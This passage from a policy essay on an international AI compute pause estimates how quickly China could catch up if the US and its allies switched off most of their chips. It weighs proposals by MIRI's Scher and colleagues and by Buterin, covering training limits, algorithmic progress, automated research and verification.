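Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In the table, a single company takes more than three years to catch up at g = 3, and more than a year even at g = 16.

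Training compute alone doesn't explain how close Chinese companies are. By the estimate in the previous section, Kimi K3 took about a twentieth of Grok 4's compute. At g = 3, that gap should put its developer nearly three years behind. To make up the difference in six months, better methods would have to reduce the compute needed about 400-fold a year, far more than anyone has measured.

Copying from American papers and models probably explains a good part of this. Benchmark scores may also make Chinese models look closer to the leaders than they are in ordinary use. Grok 4 may be a poor yardstick, since smaller American models were about as good.

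An authorization pause would stop some of the copying. With 94% of the members' chips off, their companies could serve far fewer requests, so Chinese developers would find it harder to collect new answers from American models. Chinese companies would also lose the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents they rent abroad. But they would keep the papers, published model weights and answers they had already collected.

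Six months is therefore a sensible lower estimate of the time China would need to catch up, and two years is reasonable for a state project that had to rely more on its own research. The gap could widen before a pause begins. According to Epoch AI's chip-owners page, China's share of the world's compute had been falling, and CFR expects its chip shortage to worsen as models need more compute.

### Would Chinese methods keep improving?

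In the formula, algorithmic progress continues regardless of who is working on it, but researchers need compute to test their ideas. The five leading American developers may have had about 3 million H100-equivalents for R&D in December 2025, half of their total. The state project described earlier would have about 390,000 for experiments, roughly an eighth as much.

It is unclear how much this would slow China down. Suppose the logarithm of g is proportional to the square root of the compute available for experiments. With an eighth of the compute, a threefold yearly improvement would fall to about 1.5-fold, and the state project would need more than five years instead of two. The square root is only an assumption. If progress were proportional to experiment compute, China would need about 15 years, and if researchers mattered much more than chips, the shortage would make little difference.

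There are good reasons to expect a smaller slowdown. Chinese companies have had far less compute than their American rivals for years, which has pushed them to use it more efficiently. The Shenzhen team that nearly tripled the utilization of its Ascends did so mostly through careful engineering. Many published ideas have also never been properly tested at large scale, and Chinese companies could try those before they needed many discoveries of their own.

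Researchers in the member countries could also keep developing new methods during the pause. A 94% cut would still leave them with about as much compute as all of China, and unless the members also banned research, some of it would go to testing those methods. Any results they published would help China catch up, while any they kept secret would give the members better methods when the pause ended.

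*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for any fixed limit on training compute. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block runs above a threshold, but predicts that better methods will make any threshold outdated. An expert panel would therefore lower the threshold over time, using capability tests to judge how much less compute a given level of capability now requires. If the threshold started at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and methods improved threefold a year, the panel would have to reduce it to about 10<sup>24</sup> after two years. That could work among countries that accept the panel's authority. If China stayed outside, the members would be lowering their own limit while Chinese training runs stayed the same size or grew.

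### What would happen when China caught up?

China matching a pre-pause model would be a problem for the pause's members if they want to stay ahead. Whether it would make the world more dangerous depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs.

If models become dangerous at ten times the compute of the members' last model, or 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP with the methods of 2026, a Chinese state project would need about four years to reach that level at g = 3. China could catch up with the members after two years, and it would take two more before anyone outside the pause was likely to build a catastrophic model. If models become dangerous at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a Chinese state project could reach that level within the first few months. The pause would then keep the members from building such a model but do little to stop others from building one.

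Nobody knows where that level is, so Scher and colleagues set their limit very low. Their proposed agreement would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The Chinese state project could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about four hours. The limit leaves a wide margin below today's frontier, but it makes sense only if China accepts it.

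The members could also end the pause. They would still have about 18 times as many H100-equivalents as China had at the start, and a new training run at their old scale would take only a few months. They might also benefit from some of China's progress, because Chinese companies often publish their models' weights. A Chinese project that had spent two years catching up could therefore be well behind again within a year. The members would risk less of their technical lead than "catching up" suggests, although they would have used up the time the pause was meant to give them.

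Those pausing would need some warning to restart in time. If preparing and completing a new run took six months, they would have to resume about six months before China drew level. They might not get that much notice if China caught up by linking existing data centers.

Because Buterin gives each signing body a veto, any one of them could also keep the members' chips switched off after the others wanted to resume. The veto is a useful protection against a government that wants to restart too early, but it is a serious weakness if China is outside the scheme and one of the bodies is slow, deadlocked or open to Chinese pressure. The members could agree in advance on conditions for resuming, but a body could still refuse to sign unless the chips themselves checked those conditions.

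### If AI systems do the research

The time limit depends on the largest single training run, because the formula assumes that chips outside the run don't affect how fast methods improve. That assumption would no longer hold if AI systems did much of the research. Every chip that could run a capable model would then add to the number of artificial researchers, so a country's total compute would affect how quickly its methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

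In that situation, China could make effective use of its H20s, its 950PRs and the weaker chips from smaller companies. If its models were about as good as the members', a cut of more than 94% would then leave China with more artificial researchers than the members, as well as more chips.

Huawei is also closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth, which matters a great deal for generating text, than in arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascends Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 have 1.4% of the total bandwidth of Nvidia's output, but about 0.5% of its total arithmetic speed. By 2028, the shares would be 3.2% and 1%. Based on output alone, the depth limit for 2028 would be about 97% by bandwidth and 99% by arithmetic speed.

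Epoch AI has built an index of how well chips run AI agents, which takes into account communication between chips as well as bandwidth. Epoch AI reports on its chips page that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Most of the new chips belong to companies in likely member countries, so those countries' lead in running agents may be growing faster than their lead in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also says that converting chips to H100-equivalents is most accurate for training, so estimates of who could run more artificial researchers should have wider error bars than those in the tables above.

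Automated research would probably speed up algorithmic progress too. If China's g rose from 3 to 16 because it could run millions of artificial researchers, a state project would catch up in about nine months of research plus the time for the training run. The members would be in a poor position to respond, because the chips they would need for the same work would be switched off. This is the strongest reason to be careful about a long pause without China in the 2030s. It matters much less for a pause of a year or two that starts before AI systems can do research on their own.

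### Can a pause work without China?

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover every country, because otherwise the less cautious ones will continue toward superintelligence. Even if the United States and China both halted, the next-closest country would take the lead, probably within a couple of years, unless the two enforced the halt on everyone else. They want a halt that could last for decades, and on that timescale they are surely right, because at any plausible g, China could match a model from 2026 long before 2040.

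Their agreement would limit each part of the formula. Its ceiling on training runs would limit B, and its legal bans on certain research would limit g, which an authorization lock cannot do. Inspectors would check how owners used their chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. At 25% utilization, 16 H100s would need about a month to reach the amount of training compute that requires approval and eight years to reach the banned amount. The council in charge would initially have two members, the United States and China, and each could collect its own evidence that the other was complying.

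The proposal has major drawbacks, most of which it acknowledges. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could leak secrets, and everyone would lose the benefits of better models. It also needs more trust and political will than either government had shown by October 2026.

Buterin's goal of one or two years is more modest, and he thinks a year of wartime urgency could be worth a hundred years of complacency. A pause that China could undo in two years would be nearly useless for MIRI's purpose but could be long enough for his. A pause that China could undo in six months would be too short for both.

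Buterin would still want China to take part in a pause. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then in effect force China to accept a limit on its AI hardware. Buterin considers this risky because it combines a race with a concentration of power, and he would rather limit everyone equally. Elsewhere in *d/acc*, he argues that slowing down is unstable because whoever cheats most gets ahead. If China were outside the pause, it could get ahead without cheating.

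Whether China would join is hard to predict from these numbers. By staying out, it could close much of the gap while its rivals' chips sat idle, so a government that cared only about the race would have an obvious reason to refuse. But it would lose its rented compute, and it could expect the members to restart with far more chips if it came close to catching up. A government that also feared losing control of AI would have a reason to accept limits, particularly if it shared control of them. An offer that lets China help decide when the pause ends seems much more likely to succeed than one that asks it to obey decisions made by foreign governments.

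If China stays out, the members can influence both limits most directly through what they sell it beforehand. CFR warned that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Sales have been far smaller so far. If China received that many before a pause, its unlocked stock would double to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. The depth limit would fall from 94% to 88%, below Buterin's range, and a state project would catch up about eight months sooner at g = 3.
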